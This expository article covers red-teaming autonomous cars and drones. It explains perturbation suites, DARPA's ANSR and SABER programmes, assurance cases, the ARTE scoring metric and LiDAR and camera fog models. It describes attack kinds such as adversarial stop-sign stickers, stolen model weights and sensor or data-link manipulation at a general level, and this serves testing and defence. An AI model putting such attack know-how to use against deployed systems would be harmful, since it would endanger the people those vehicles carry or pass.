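# Red-teaming autonomous systems with confounding perturbations and measuring the loss of performance

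## What the red team tests, and where the method comes from

To red-team an autonomous system, such as a car, drone or warehouse robot, a team separate from its developers looks for conditions in which the developers' claims about it fail. The team mostly examines the autonomy stack, the linked programs that turn sensor data into action. The team disturbs the system's inputs, surroundings or task in a controlled way, measures performance with and without the disturbance, and reports the difference, called the degradation.

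The method comes from several fields. Companies have long paid outsiders to break into their computer networks, which is how the term "red team" entered software. Machine-learning researchers found that small changes to an image can change a classifier's answer, while vehicle testers and roboticists already had tracks and simulators for staging hazards. The phrase "confounding perturbations" comes from a 2022 American military research programme.

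### The parts of an autonomy stack

Take a small driverless delivery van on a city street with parked cars on both sides. Its software typically divides the work among four parts. (Some newer vehicles merge several of them into one neural network, but the jobs are the same.)

Perception receives raw camera images, laser scanner distances, radar returns and satellite positioning data. It passes on the van's place on the map and a list of objects, each with a type, position, size and speed. Prediction receives that list and its recent history, and passes on one or more likely paths for each moving object over the next few seconds. Planning receives the objects, the predicted paths, the map and the delivery route. It passes on a trajectory, which sets the van's intended position and speed at each moment of the next several seconds. Control receives the trajectory and the van's measured speed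 and heading, and sends steering, throttle and brake commands to the motors many times a second.

An error in one part of this chain affects every part after it. Suppose a man steps out between two parked cars carrying a flat-packed wardrobe that hides most of his body. Perception labels him as street furniture. Prediction treats street furniture as stationary, so it computes no path for him. The planner then treats the lane ahead as free and holds 30 km/h, and the controller follows that trajectory to the centimetre. The van hits the man even though prediction, planning and control all worked as their designers intended.

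Drones have much the same parts. *Shrinking POMCP* (2024), a paper on a drone that searches for targets in a city, treats perception, belief update, planning and navigation as one problem. In *NEUSIS* (2024), Cai, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues built a simulated search drone with three components. The first finds cars in the camera images and estimates their positions, the second combines these noisy sightings into a probabilistic model of the world, and the third plans the flight.

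They also swapped components in and out, and found that the world model's benefit depended on the planner. With a standard planner that sweeps an area methodically, adding the world model raised the share of targets found only from 36.2% to 36.3%. With the team's own planner, it raised the share from 40.3% to 61.8%, presumably because that planner uses the model's map of likely target locations to choose where to fly. Testing the world model only with the standard planner would have missed nearly all of this benefit.

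### Nominal and perturbed conditions

The red team measures degradation against a nominal condition, in which the system runs undisturbed. For the van, this might be a fixed set of delivery routes on dry roads, in daylight, with ordinary traffic. A perturbation is a controlled change to the sensor data, the scene, the behaviour of others or the task. Its severity is its strength on a stated scale. For fog, the scale could be visibility, reduced to 200 metres, then 100, then 50. Without a stated scale, two teams that both report results "in fog" may have run quite different tests. If the van completes 95 of 100 deliveries in the nominal condition and 80 of 100 at 50 metres' visibility, the degradation at that severity is 15 percentage points.

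Whether such a result counts against the developer depends on the operational design domain, the conditions in which the developer says the system is meant to work. Suppose the van's domain covers streets with limits up to 50 km/h, in daylight, in rain but not in snow. A missed cyclist in heavy rain at noon then refutes the developer's claim. Snow is outside the domain, so a miss there does not refute it, though it may still be useful to know about. If the developer also claims that the van recognises snow and pulls over, snow is a fair test of that second claim.

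The last distinction is whether the system's outputs affect what its sensors receive next. In open-loop testing, they don't. The team takes a recorded drive, adds rain to the images, runs perception on them and counts the missed objects, and the next image is the same whatever the software computed. In closed-loop testing, in a simulator or on a track, the outputs move the van and so change its next sensor readings. A pedestrian who drops out of the object list for two frames lowers an open-loop score by the same amount whether or not the van would have braked in time, and only a closed-loop test can show whether it would have. Open-loop tests are cheap and exactly repeatable, however, so most teams will want both.

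### The ANSR programme

In June 2022 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, invited proposals for work on hybrid AI, meaning systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols such as rules, maps and logic. The invitation, DARPA's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), addressed a problem that an earlier programme, Assured Autonomy, had left unsolved. Assured Autonomy had produced tools that find failures in learned components, and monitors that trigger a fallback when a component strays from expected behaviour. Finding defects became faster, but repairing them still meant retraining, with no guarantee that it would work. A fallback that triggers too often also ruins the mission, even though it keeps people safe.

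DARPA blamed the way neural networks learn. A network can fit its training data well without modelling the causes that produced the data, so it performs well only on similar data. The agency therefore asked for "trustworthy" systems, which it defined as robust to both "domain-informed" and adversarial perturbations, supported by a framework that weighs evidence about safety and risk, and predictable against some specification. DARPA's *ANSR*, the programme's undated web page, repeats this definition.

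The programme had four groups of contractors. One would develop algorithms, a second would develop methods for assuring them, and a third would supply the drone platform and the demonstrations. The fourth was to "act as a red team that probes the validity of assurance claims". It would do so with adversarial tests that employ confounding perturbations, and it would quantify the loss of system performance. (Red-teaming AI for the battlefield has since become the whole subject of another DARPA programme, SABER.)

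In September 2023, DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* named the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory as the evaluator. It listed SRI International, Vanderbilt University, the University of California, Berkeley and Collins Aerospace as developers of both algorithms and assurance methods. The Johns Hopkins laboratory was in neither group, which suggests that the evaluator was independent of the developers.

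The test case was a surveillance mission. At present a soldier flies the drone remotely, watches the video, tells adversaries from bystanders and decides where to look next. Under ANSR the soldier would only mark an area of a crowded city. The system would do the rest and build what the military calls a common operating picture, a shared, regularly updated record of who and what is where. In its launch statement, DARPA (2022) expected the picture to cover friendly, hostile and neutral parties as well as dangerous and safe corridors. The drone would also carry a payload for "effects", a military term that includes weapons, and a human would supervise their use. Collision avoidance and mission performance therefore mattered for more than research.

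DARPA planned three phases. The first, lasting 18 months, would divide the mission into parts and test them in game-like simulations. Flying would be tested with perfect perception assumed, recognition with a human guiding the flight, and assembly of the operating picture with both flying and recognition assumed. The second phase, lasting 15 months, would join the parts into a closed loop. The third, also 15 months, would end in live exercises at military sites, with feedback from soldiers.

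Keno, Pioch and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy*, describe the simulator for the first phase, which applied that separation strictly. For teams working on flight, the simulator reported a target's true location as soon as the target entered the drone's camera frame. For teams working on perception, a planner computed flight paths in advance that guaranteed a view of every target. A perception error could not send the drone down the wrong street in either setup, so the simulator could not reproduce the drone's equivalent of the wardrobe accident. It did offer more than 9,000 scenario variations, with changes in flight path and altitude, snow, rain, dust, fog, wind, foliage and camera noise. Even light snow can hide the colour of a car that the drone has to find by colour.

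DARPA also wanted the programme's evaluators to apply "semantic variations", such as changes to the movement and types of entities in a scene, and set a target of less than 5% degradation. How strict that target is depends on the metric and on whether 5% means percentage points or a share of nominal performance. The nominal condition is also somewhat questionable, because the announcement equates the baseline scenarios with the training scenarios. A system usually does best on scenes it has trained on, so some of the measured loss would appear on any new street, even an undisturbed one. To isolate the effect of the perturbation, the red team would need undisturbed scenes that are also new to the system.

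The 5% was a goal, one of the measures the government could use to judge whether the work deserved more money. DARPA also demanded an order-of-magnitude improvement over existing baselines, which were low. It projected baseline accuracy of 60% for recognising objects from moderate amounts of training data, and 30 to 40% or less for recognising activities.

No red-team scores from ANSR appear to be public as of October 2026. DARPA's programme page lists aims but no results. Keno and colleagues, writing when live field tests were still to come, describe the scenarios but give no scores. The Johns Hopkins laboratory may have reported scores in technical papers that circulate less widely.

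Cai and colleagues, a development team funded by DARPA, report that their complete system found 61.8% of its targets in the programme's simulator, against 29.6% for a baseline of off-the-shelf components. The missions lasted five minutes in a neighbourhood 500 metres square, and a target counted as found if the system placed it within 5 metres of its true position. This is a good result for the hybrid approach, but it compares two systems on the same missions, whereas a red team needs to compare one system with and without the disturbance.

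Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* gives June 2025 budget figures for the programme of $19 million for fiscal 2025 and $4 million for fiscal 2026. Its analyst, Vincent Carchidi, attributes the drop to a reshuffling of budget lines and, "likely", to the programme nearing its end. The second reason is his inference, but it fits the original plan, which had three phases totalling 48 months from a budgeting start date of January 2023.

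### What "confounding" means

DARPA did not define "confounding" in the announcement, and the word has two easily confused meanings. In everyday English, to confound someone is to confuse or mislead them. In statistics, a confounder is a variable that influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect, making the two look more closely connected than they are.

Suppose the van's logs show that it misses more cyclists in fog. In this city, fog comes mostly at dawn, when low sun also shines into the cameras. The hour affects both the fog and the misses, so the fog may not be causing the misses. A red team can remove this flaw in the comparison by controlling the fog directly and holding the hour fixed.

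The everyday meaning fits ANSR better. DARPA described the red team's task twice in nearly the same words, once with "confounding perturbations" and once with "semantic variations", and compared the exercise to red-teaming in computer security. Below, a confounding perturbation is one meant to mislead the system while the correct behaviour stays well defined. It often breaks a regularity the system learned to rely on.

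Both halves of that definition matter. If nearly everyone who crossed the road in the van's training data used a striped crossing, the network may have learned to respond to the stripes as much as to the people. A woman who crosses in the middle of the block breaks that pattern, and the van must still stop for her. The statistical sense of "confounding" also applies here, since the location of the crossing explains both the stripes and the people in the images. An image so degraded that nobody could tell a person from a post has no right label, so the label the network gives it shows little about its perception. The van as a whole may still have a right action, which is to slow down.

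For the drone simulator, Cai and colleagues describe decoy cars of the same type and colour as the target, placed outside the search area. A system that matches only on "red sedan" will report a decoy, which is clearly an error given the mission description.

Red teams use four kinds of perturbation. Sensor perturbations alter the data the van receives but not the street, as when the team adds noise or raindrops to the camera image. Scene-content perturbations change the street or the task itself, for instance by putting a person on a mobility scooter where the training data had cyclists. Attacker-optimised perturbations are changes computed to cause an error, such as a sticker pattern tuned until the van no longer detects a stop sign. Searched scenarios come from an algorithm that varies ordinary conditions, such as a pedestrian's walking speed and the position of a parked lorry, until it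 finds a combination in which the van fails. These kinds overlap because the first two concern what changes and the last two concern how the team picks the change. The sticker on the stop sign, for example, is also a scene-content perturbation.

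## Turning a safety claim into a test that an independent team can run

Before a red team chooses a perturbation, it needs a claim that a test could prove wrong. "Our van is robust in bad weather" doesn't qualify, because the developer can answer any bad result by saying that the rain was unusually heavy, or that a van that fails to detect one pedestrian in fifty is still robust.

### From a claim to a test

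Safety engineers organise their claims in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), written mainly for government test teams, describes a common form. The developer states a top-level claim and breaks it into subclaims until each is specific enough to support with evidence. The developer then explains why the evidence supports the claim, and records and answers "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt the case.

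The top-level claim might be that the delivery van is acceptably safe on city streets in daylight and rain. One subclaim is that the van still brakes for pedestrians when it rains. The evidence is 400 simulated crossings in rain, and the argument is that the simulator reproduces what rain does to the sensors.

A red team can attack any of these. It can find a rainy crossing where the van hits the pedestrian, which counts against the subclaim. It can discover that the developers trained the van on the same 400 crossings, which weakens the evidence. Or it can show that the simulator blurs the camera images but leaves the laser scanner's returns untouched, although real rain scatters laser light. The 400 results would then be accurate, but we could learn little from them about how the van performs in real rain.

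To make the subclaim refutable, the developer has to name the conditions, the performance measure, the permitted loss and the confidence. Suppose the conditions are a straight street with a 30 km/h limit, in daylight, with 2 to 10 mm of rain an hour. An adult steps out from between parked cars when the van is 25 metres away, which leaves it room to stop even on a wet road. The measure is the share of crossings in which the van stops without touching the person. The permitted loss is 2 percentage points from the rate for the same crossings in the dry, and the confidence is 95%. The claim also needs a minimum rate in the dry, say 97%, because otherwise a van that hits 40% of pedestrians in the dry and 41% in the rain would pass.

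Now the team runs 400 crossings in each condition, and the van stops in 396 of the dry ones, or 99%. There are three possible outcomes:

| Stops in the rain | Measured loss | Plausible range for the true loss (95% confidence) | Verdict on the 2-point limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 396 of 400 | 0 points | about −1 to 1 | Supported |
| 384 of 400 | 3 points | about 1 to 5 | Undecided |
| 372 of 400 | 6 points | about 3 to 9 | Refuted |

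Most arguments are about the middle row, where the result is undecided. The developer will say that nobody has shown the loss to be above 2 points, and the red team will say that nobody has shown it to be below. They should agree beforehand on which side has the burden of proof. For a safety claim, it seems right to treat an undecided result as not yet supporting the claim, and to have the developer pay for the extra runs that would narrow the range.

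In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a study for the US military, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) list what testers of any system must identify: its tasks, measurable outcomes, the conditions likely to affect those outcomes, and test points that allow inferences across the conditions. In their view, AI does not change this list, but it makes the standard techniques for each step less effective.

### What a failure refutes, and what silence proves

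Suppose the team finds a crossing where the van hits a man holding a dark umbrella. This one case refutes a claim that the van always stops, but not a claimed collision rate, which allows for some collisions. The team also can't calculate a rate from failures it searched for. If it tried thousands of umbrellas and kept the worst ten, "ten collisions out of ten" would be almost no evidence of how often the van hits people with umbrellas. To estimate that rate, the team has to choose its crossings by a rule it set before testing.

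The failure must also be fair, meaning that it happens inside the operational design domain and the right behaviour is clear. The team must be able to reproduce it on the same version at least some of the time. Such a failure counts against the subclaim about rain and any claim that depends on it, including the top-level claim, but not against a separate claim about recognising snow.

A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret. A team could report no collisions in 10,000 runs even though the pedestrian wore a bright coat and crossed an empty road in 9,900 of them. Readers need a search log to check this. A useful log records every perturbation the team tried, the ranges it drew them from, how it chose the next one, the near misses, the software version, and the hours and computing time it used. A reader might then find that no run combined heavy rain with an umbrella.

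The log can't show how good the team was at finding faults. To check, the developers could plant one, for example by supplying a second version of the software that ignores anyone under an umbrella, without telling the team what is wrong with it. If the team misses the planted fault, its failure to find others is weak evidence that there are none. Even a skilled team with a complete log tests only the variations that somebody thought of, so unknown hazards remain.

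### What independence requires

Developers make poor red teams for their own systems. *Red Teaming for Program Managers* (Robbins, Clem and colleagues, 2007), a course from the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, gives the reasons as sayings, including "You Find What You Look For" and "You Can't Say Your Baby is Ugly". The first is about knowledge, since an engineer who never thought of umbrellas while designing the van is unlikely to think of them while testing it, and the second is about incentives. A separate team helps with both problems, but only if it and the developers agree on some rules.

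The developers should hand over one version of the system, including its code, trained networks, maps and sensor calibration, and not change it until the red team has finished. If an update arrives between the tests in dry weather and the tests in rain, nobody can separate the effect of the rain from the effect of the update. This requirement is hard to reconcile with modern software practice. The Department of Defense, for example, recommends continuous testing by a single team with rapid feedback, so that developers learn of faults early. Both approaches can work if the developers run their own tests on daily versions and the red team reserves its own test cases for versions that someone intends to deploy.

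The developers should know the claim and the operational design domain, but not the perturbation suite. If they learn that the suite contains dark umbrellas, they can add umbrella pictures to the training data and pass without making the van any better at recognising half-hidden people in general. The Department's advice on AI models is also to keep the test data independent of the training data and to update it regularly. Secrecy does prevent the developers from objecting in advance to a case that lies outside the domain. A third party could instead decide whether each case falls within the domain before the runs, when nobody knows yet which cases the van will fail.

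The pass criteria have to be written down before the first run. The Department asks programmes to document their risk tolerance and acceptable ranges of behaviour "before deployment". That is good advice, but the deadline is rather late, because a programme could meet it and still choose its pass mark after seeing the scores.

The red team also needs control over its report. A developer may reasonably correct factual errors or ask for a delay before the details of an attack become public, but it shouldn't choose which results appear. If the developer could remove the 28 collisions in the worst row of the table above, the report would falsely suggest that the van never hits anyone in the rain.

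After a repair, the team should repeat the exact crossing that failed, then run new crossings of the same kind that the developers haven't seen. It should also repeat the nominal runs, because the repair may have made the van brake for every umbrella on the pavement. Robbins and colleagues recommend keeping the attack tools for repeating the original test and for checking later versions. The Department accepts lighter testing of changes to noncritical software, provided that the developers have isolated it from the safety-critical code. Applying this to an autonomy stack needs some care, because the same guidebook warns that hidden coupling between modules can let failures spread and obscure their causes.

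The guidebook is advice and explicitly "not a directive", whereas UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a developer to write a safety case, meaning an assurance case about safety, and have an independent assessor examine it. The standard prescribes no particular test and no pass mark, so the assessor mostly judges whether the arguments and evidence support the claims. An assessor who only reads the safety case depends on the tests that the developer chose to run. A red team can run other tests, but it may miss a bad argument if that is all it does. Its results can enter the safety case as evidence or as defeaters.

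### How much the team may see

Two teams can run the same tests and be entitled to different conclusions, because one of them could look inside the system.

| Access | What the team can use | What a failure shows | What finding nothing shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Code, trained networks, internal signals | The weakness exists, though an outsider might not find it | The most that a search can show, within the range searched |
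| Partial | Some internals, such as the object list or design documents | Someone with the same partial knowledge could exploit it | Less, since the weakness may lie in a hidden part |
| None | Only the van's visible behaviour | An outsider could exploit it | Little, since the team may have looked in the wrong places |

Porter and colleagues argue that testers should have as much access as possible, because a black box (a system whose inner workings they can't see) prevents inferences about untested scenarios. The van that learned to respond to the stripes of a crossing illustrates this. A team without access might see it stop at all 50 striped crossings but at only 5 of 10 places without stripes. The team can report those 60 runs and suspect that the van relies on the stripes. A team with access can also measure how strongly the network responds to the stripes, predict failures on streets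 it hasn't tried, and test those predictions.

Commercial concerns often hinder independent testing. Porter and colleagues report that companies' proprietary concerns had already turned several otherwise transparent systems into black boxes for military testers. They recommend that the government acquire rights to the decision-making software, which is presumably much easier before signing the contract than after.

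For deliberate attacks, testing with full access can overstate the risk. Academic researchers often assume that the attacker has the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and clean control over its inputs. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), which announces a programme on red-teaming military AI, treats the resulting attack scores as an upper bound that real attackers may not reach. The right level of access therefore depends on the claim. A team with no access should test the claim that a stranger with a printer can't make the van miss a stop sign, while the claim that nobody can do so calls for a team with full access and a lot of time.

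### SABER

SABER is DARPA's attempt to build a model red team for vehicles and drones that use AI. According to DARPA, nobody had demonstrated attacks on such AI in operational settings, so the risks were largely unknown.

The programme has three technical teams. The first, made up of contractors, develops attack techniques and combines them into one toolkit. The second, made up of developers, lends its existing systems. The third, a government team, plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and evaluates the outcome. The attackers may use physical objects, adversarial AI, hacking and electronic warfare, but the attack has to work through the AI. They may steal a model's weights to design a better attack, for example, but may not take over the steering directly. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, programme manager Nathaniel Bastian said that earlier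 work had been "overly focused on the model". An attacker could also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors or the data links.

DARPA planned two nine-month series of exercises. In the first, a ground vehicle drives itself across terrain to a goal, and the red team tries to lower its average speed. In the second, a drone flies reconnaissance or strike missions, and the red team tries to lower its success rate. Each series has week-long experiments in months one, three, six and nine. In month one, the red team may use only existing techniques, which gives a baseline.

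The announcement rules out advance access for the red team, including passwords, model weights and backdoors installed on the sensors. But DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that the team will receive general information about each system and that the experiments will cover several levels of access, from "white-box" to "hidden-box". If DARPA runs the same attacks at each level, it could measure how much inside knowledge helps an attacker, which would be more useful than a single score.

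DARPA scores the red team with the AI Red Team Effectiveness metric, or ARTE:

ARTE = 1 / (w₁P + w₂T + w₃C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without the attack. T and C are the time and cost of generating and delivering the attack, each scaled between zero and one. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to one. Smaller values of P, T and C are better for the attacker, so a higher ARTE means a more effective red team. DARPA wanted ARTE to rise above the baseline by 10% in month three, 20% in month six and 40% in month nine.

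Suppose an attack cuts the vehicle's average speed from 6 metres a second to 3, so P is 0.5. If T is 0.4, C is 0.3 and the weights are equal, the sum in the brackets is 0.4 and ARTE is 2.5. The month-nine target would be 3.5. The team could reach it by roughly halving the time and cost of the attack, without slowing the vehicle further.

Equal weights can also favor a team that does nothing. Such a team leaves P at 1 but spends no time or money, so it scores 3 and beats the team that halved the vehicle's speed. DARPA can prevent this by giving P more weight. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, doing nothing scores 1.25 and the speed-halving attack scores about 2.1. The announcement leaves the weights open and lets them differ between the two series. The scaling of time and cost will be based on the baseline results. This approach is defensible if DARPA then fixes the weights and scaling before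 the later experiments.

The definition of P also needs care. Bastian's (2025) slides for prospective bidders, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, also divide performance under attack by performance without it, but for the drone they list the mission failure rate as the numerator. Taken literally, this would make P rise and the red team's score fall as the attack got stronger. The announcement avoids this problem by dividing success under attack by success without it. Bastian also calls the inverse of the metric a proxy for operational security risk, but the inverse falls as attacks improve, so a low value would have to mean a high risk.

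According to DARPA, ARTE measures the government team's performance more directly than the contractors', so the contractors are judged by how much the score rises. Because the score combines an attack's effect with its time and cost, anyone who wants to know how much performance the vehicle lost needs P by itself. It would also help if someone outside the government team computed P, because that team carries out the attacks and evaluates them. The team is independent of the developers but has an interest in a high score.

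Including time in the metric is a good idea, however. Porter and colleagues had recommended that testers compare how quickly adversaries can develop exploits with how quickly defenders can counter them. SABER covers the adversary's side of that comparison. Making the systems more robust is outside its scope, though DARPA says the developers will get feedback.

No SABER scores appear to be public as of October 2026, and it would be early for them. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems in February. The software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. DARPA's schedule puts the first baseline experiment in month five of the programme, which would be between June and September 2026, counting from these awards. The public may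 not see many results later either, because DARPA must approve every publication and much of the work is secret.

### Anecdotes or measurements?

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper about generative AI, collects several doubts about whether red teams measure anything. One review, which drew on a public red-teaming challenge at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, concluded that red teaming can't effectively assess the harms of AI deployed in society. Anthropic, an AI developer, has described red teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can prepare the way for quantitative evaluation. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, object that red teams focus on flaws in individual models and overlook how models, users and surroundings interact.

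The last complaint is weaker for vehicles, because a team can put the whole van on a track with people and traffic around it. The complaint that the evidence is anecdotal still applies. A video of the van hitting a man carrying an umbrella proves that this can happen, but a buyer can't tell from it how often it happens or whether another team would have found it.

In 2007, Robbins and colleagues treated hypothesis testing as a distinct type of red-teaming, in which the team states a hypothesis that it can confirm or reject and plans its measurements beforehand. A team can go further and pre-register its suite by depositing the perturbations, severities, sampling rule and pass mark with a third party before the first run, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the results. The team can then take its hypothesis from the umbrella video, write a new set of crossings, half with umbrellas and half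 without, and measure the difference on cases that it didn't pick for their outcome. Readers can judge the earlier search from its log, which shows how many attempts the team made for each failure it found.

The Department of Defense also distinguishes experimentation from certification. In experimentation, testers explore what a system might do, and the success criteria may change during the work. A team's report is misleading if the team explored freely but presents the result as if it had followed a fixed plan.

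Even with pre-registration and logs, the results depend on how skilled the team is and how current the tests are. A better team will find worse failures in the same van, so a comparison between two vans needs the same team, or equally good ones, with the same hours and access. The US standards institute NIST points out that security evaluations have to keep evolving because attackers do, and it favours competitions in which people attack real models and defences. But if the test suite changes every year, nobody can tell whether the van improved or the test got easier. A reasonable compromise is to keep part of the suite secret and unchanged for comparison, and to replace the rest with new attacks as they appear.

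## Perturbing what the sensors receive

A sensor perturbation doesn't change the physical scene, so a red team can record one drive and replay it a hundred times with a different disturbance each time. These tests take little effort to run, but they are easy to get wrong because a few lines of code can produce data that no real sensor would record.

### Building the disturbances

A camera image is a grid of brightness values, and most camera perturbations are arithmetic on that grid. To add noise, the red team adds a random number to each pixel. To blur the image, it replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, taken along a line for motion blur or over a disc for bad focus. It can also simulate glare by brightening a region until the detail disappears, or mud on the lens by adding a dark patch.

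Raindrops on the lens are harder to simulate because they last from one frame to the next. *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) simulates each drop as a particle that sticks to the glass and drifts across the view over many frames. The van's software may be able to average out noise that changes with every frame, but not a drop that covers the same cyclist for two seconds.

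A laser scanner, or LiDAR, sends out pulses and times their reflections. It produces a cloud of points, each with a position and an intensity. The team can delete points at random, delete every point from some of the scanner's stacked beams, shift points slightly, or add points where there is nothing.

A van that combines the two sensors can also make errors when each of them works perfectly. If someone knocks the scanner's mount by one degree, the measured position of a point 50 metres away shifts 0.9 metres sideways, which may put a pedestrian's laser points on the wall beside him. If the van is travelling at 30 km/h and an image arrives 100 milliseconds late, the van has moved 0.8 metres since the camera took it. The team can reproduce these faults by rotating the point cloud, pairing a laser scan with an older image, or repeating or dropping a frame.

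Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiCorrupt*, put together ten perturbations for detectors that use both sensors. These are eight of them:

| Perturbation | Sensor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog (visibility) | Both | 300 m | 150 m | 50 m |
| Snowfall | Both | 5 mm/h | 35 mm/h | 70 mm/h |
| Beams left, out of 32 | LiDAR | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Points deleted | LiDAR | 70% | 80% | 90% |
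| Misalignment (share of data affected) | Both | 1° (20%) | 2° (40%) | 3° (60%) |
| Frozen frames | Both | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Lost camera frames | Camera | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Motion blur (size of random jitter) | Both | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

An engineer could check most of these units on a real van. However, the levels are uneven. The mildest fog leaves 300 metres of visibility, which would hardly affect a city van, while the mildest point deletion removes 70% of the points.

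### Designing a suite

The team bases its list of hazards on the operational design domain. If the van's developer claims daylight, rain, and fog with at least 100 metres' visibility, the hazards include fog, rain, drops on the lens and low sun. The team adds faults that can happen in any weather, such as a dead laser beam, a knocked mount, or an overloaded computer that delivers images late. The domain may not mention these faults, so the team should ask whether the van is meant to carry on or to notice the fault and stop. The list should also include both widespread and local perturbations. *SARFusion* (2026) points out that weather often affects the whole scene, while occlusion or a local sensor fault may affect a single object in it.

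For each hazard, the team picks a model and sets the severities, with at least one inside the domain, one at its edge and one beyond it. For the van's fog, these could be visibilities of 200, 100 and 50 metres. Only the first two test the developer's claim.

The team then checks that the original answer is still correct after the perturbation. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, inspected 38 kinds of image perturbation by hand. They removed those that changed the scene too much, such as rotations that can turn the road upside down, because even a person couldn't give a valid driving command from the resulting image. If a perturbation moves objects within the image, the team has to move their labels to match.

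Bad weather can hide objects that are still in the labels. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) simulates 666 driving scenes in clear air and at three fog densities, using the same labels for every version. The labels cover vehicles up to 100 metres away. In the densest fog, an object 50 metres away keeps 5% of its contrast, so a car at 100 metres keeps 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. A detector tested on these labels loses points for missing cars that nobody could see. The red team should either leave such objects out of the score or report the results by distance. It can also test the whole van and record whether it slows down.

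The last check is whether the data are physically possible across all the sensors. Fog that dims the camera must also weaken the LiDAR. It should not affect the radar much, because radar waves are about 4 millimetres long and pass almost freely through fog droplets, which are at least a hundred times smaller. Panwar and colleagues left the radar data alone, reasoning that adding fog to it would create a failure that doesn't happen on real roads.

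### A fog model, worked through

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, needed LiDAR fog that was fast enough to run on a moving car. Their rule gives each laser point a probability of surviving:

P(d) = exp(−αd)

Here d is the distance from the scanner in metres, and α sets the severity. For each point, the software computes P, draws a random number between 0 and 1, and deletes the point if the number is larger than P. With α = 0.02 per metre, the survival rates are:

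| Distance | 10 m | 25 m | 50 m | 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points that survive | 82% | 61% | 37% | 14% |

A pedestrian 50 metres away who returns 40 points in clear air keeps about 15 of them.

The team could describe this fog by its visibility in metres, using the standard definition of visibility as the distance V at which contrast falls to 5%. If contrast falls with distance d as exp(−αd), then exp(−αV) = 0.05, so V = ln(20)/α, or roughly 3/α. An α of 0.02 corresponds to 150 metres. Panwar and colleagues set their fog this way, with α at 0.06, 0.03 and 0.018 for visibilities of 50, 100 and about 165 metres.

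α does not mean the same thing in the two formulas, because the visibility formula describes light that crosses the fog once, and a laser pulse has to cross it twice. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2021) shows that fog multiplies the returning power by exp(−2αd), which leaves 14% at 50 metres in this fog. A scanner registers a reflection if it is strong enough, so the 14% is not a survival probability either. In the same fog, the scanner might always register a road sign and never register a dark coat.

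It would be safer to measure α. The team sets up boards at known distances, waits for fog or rents a fog chamber, reads the visibility from a meter, and counts the returns as a fraction of those in clear air. If 70% survive at 20 metres and 41% at 50 metres, then −ln(0.70)/20 and −ln(0.41)/50 are both about 0.018, which is α for this scanner, this kind of board and this visibility. If the two values disagreed, the exponential would be the wrong curve. The team can repeat the measurement in thicker and thinner fog to build a table that converts visibility into α.

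Even with a calibrated α, the rule can make the test too easy because it deletes points independently. The chance that all 40 of the pedestrian's points vanish is about one in a hundred million. Real fog could remove all of them at once if he wears a dark coat, because all his reflections would then be weak.

The rule also doesn't add false returns, so a team using it can't find out whether the van brakes for fog. Fog droplets reflect some of the pulse, and if this reflection is stronger than the object's, the scanner reports a point in mid-air close to the van. In foggy drives from a public dataset, Hahner and colleagues found many such points where the beam met open space, but hardly any where it met something solid at moderate range, such as a hill beside the road. Their model reproduces this by computing the reflections from the object and the fog and keeping the stronger one. Lambertenghi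 and colleagues instead add artificial points near the scanner.

The number of false returns depends on more than visibility. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, calculate backscatter as 0.046/V, a common approximation in which V is visibility. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) argues that such a fixed relation misrepresents fog because scattering depends on droplet sizes. Most of these models also assume uniform fog, but real fog is often patchy.

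The simple rule's advantage is speed. It took about 2 milliseconds per scan, while two physical fog models took 440 and 570 milliseconds, too slow for a scanner whose data must be returned within 200 milliseconds. The team can wait when it uses recorded data, so it should use a physical model in that case.

The matching camera fog mixes each pixel's clear colour J with the colour of the fog, A:

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), where t = exp(−αd)

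At 50 metres with α = 0.02, the pixel is 37% street and 63% fog. Calculating this mix requires a distance for every pixel. Mohamed and Huang found that filling in the gaps between laser points could place the sky 40 to 50 metres away, which left it unrealistically clear. They switched to a network that estimates distance from the image alone. Its typical error within laser range was 3.9 metres, compared with 1.9 for the gap-filling method, but it correctly placed the sky far away. One visibility setting then controls the fog in both sensors.

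### From ImageNet-C to the driving libraries

The practice of testing with fixed sets of corruptions comes from image classification. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applied 15 corruptions at five severities to a standard set of photographs to create ImageNet-C. Its fog is a randomly generated texture that can't thicken with distance, because the photographs don't record distances. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) applied the same 15 corruptions to images used to test object detection, including street scenes.

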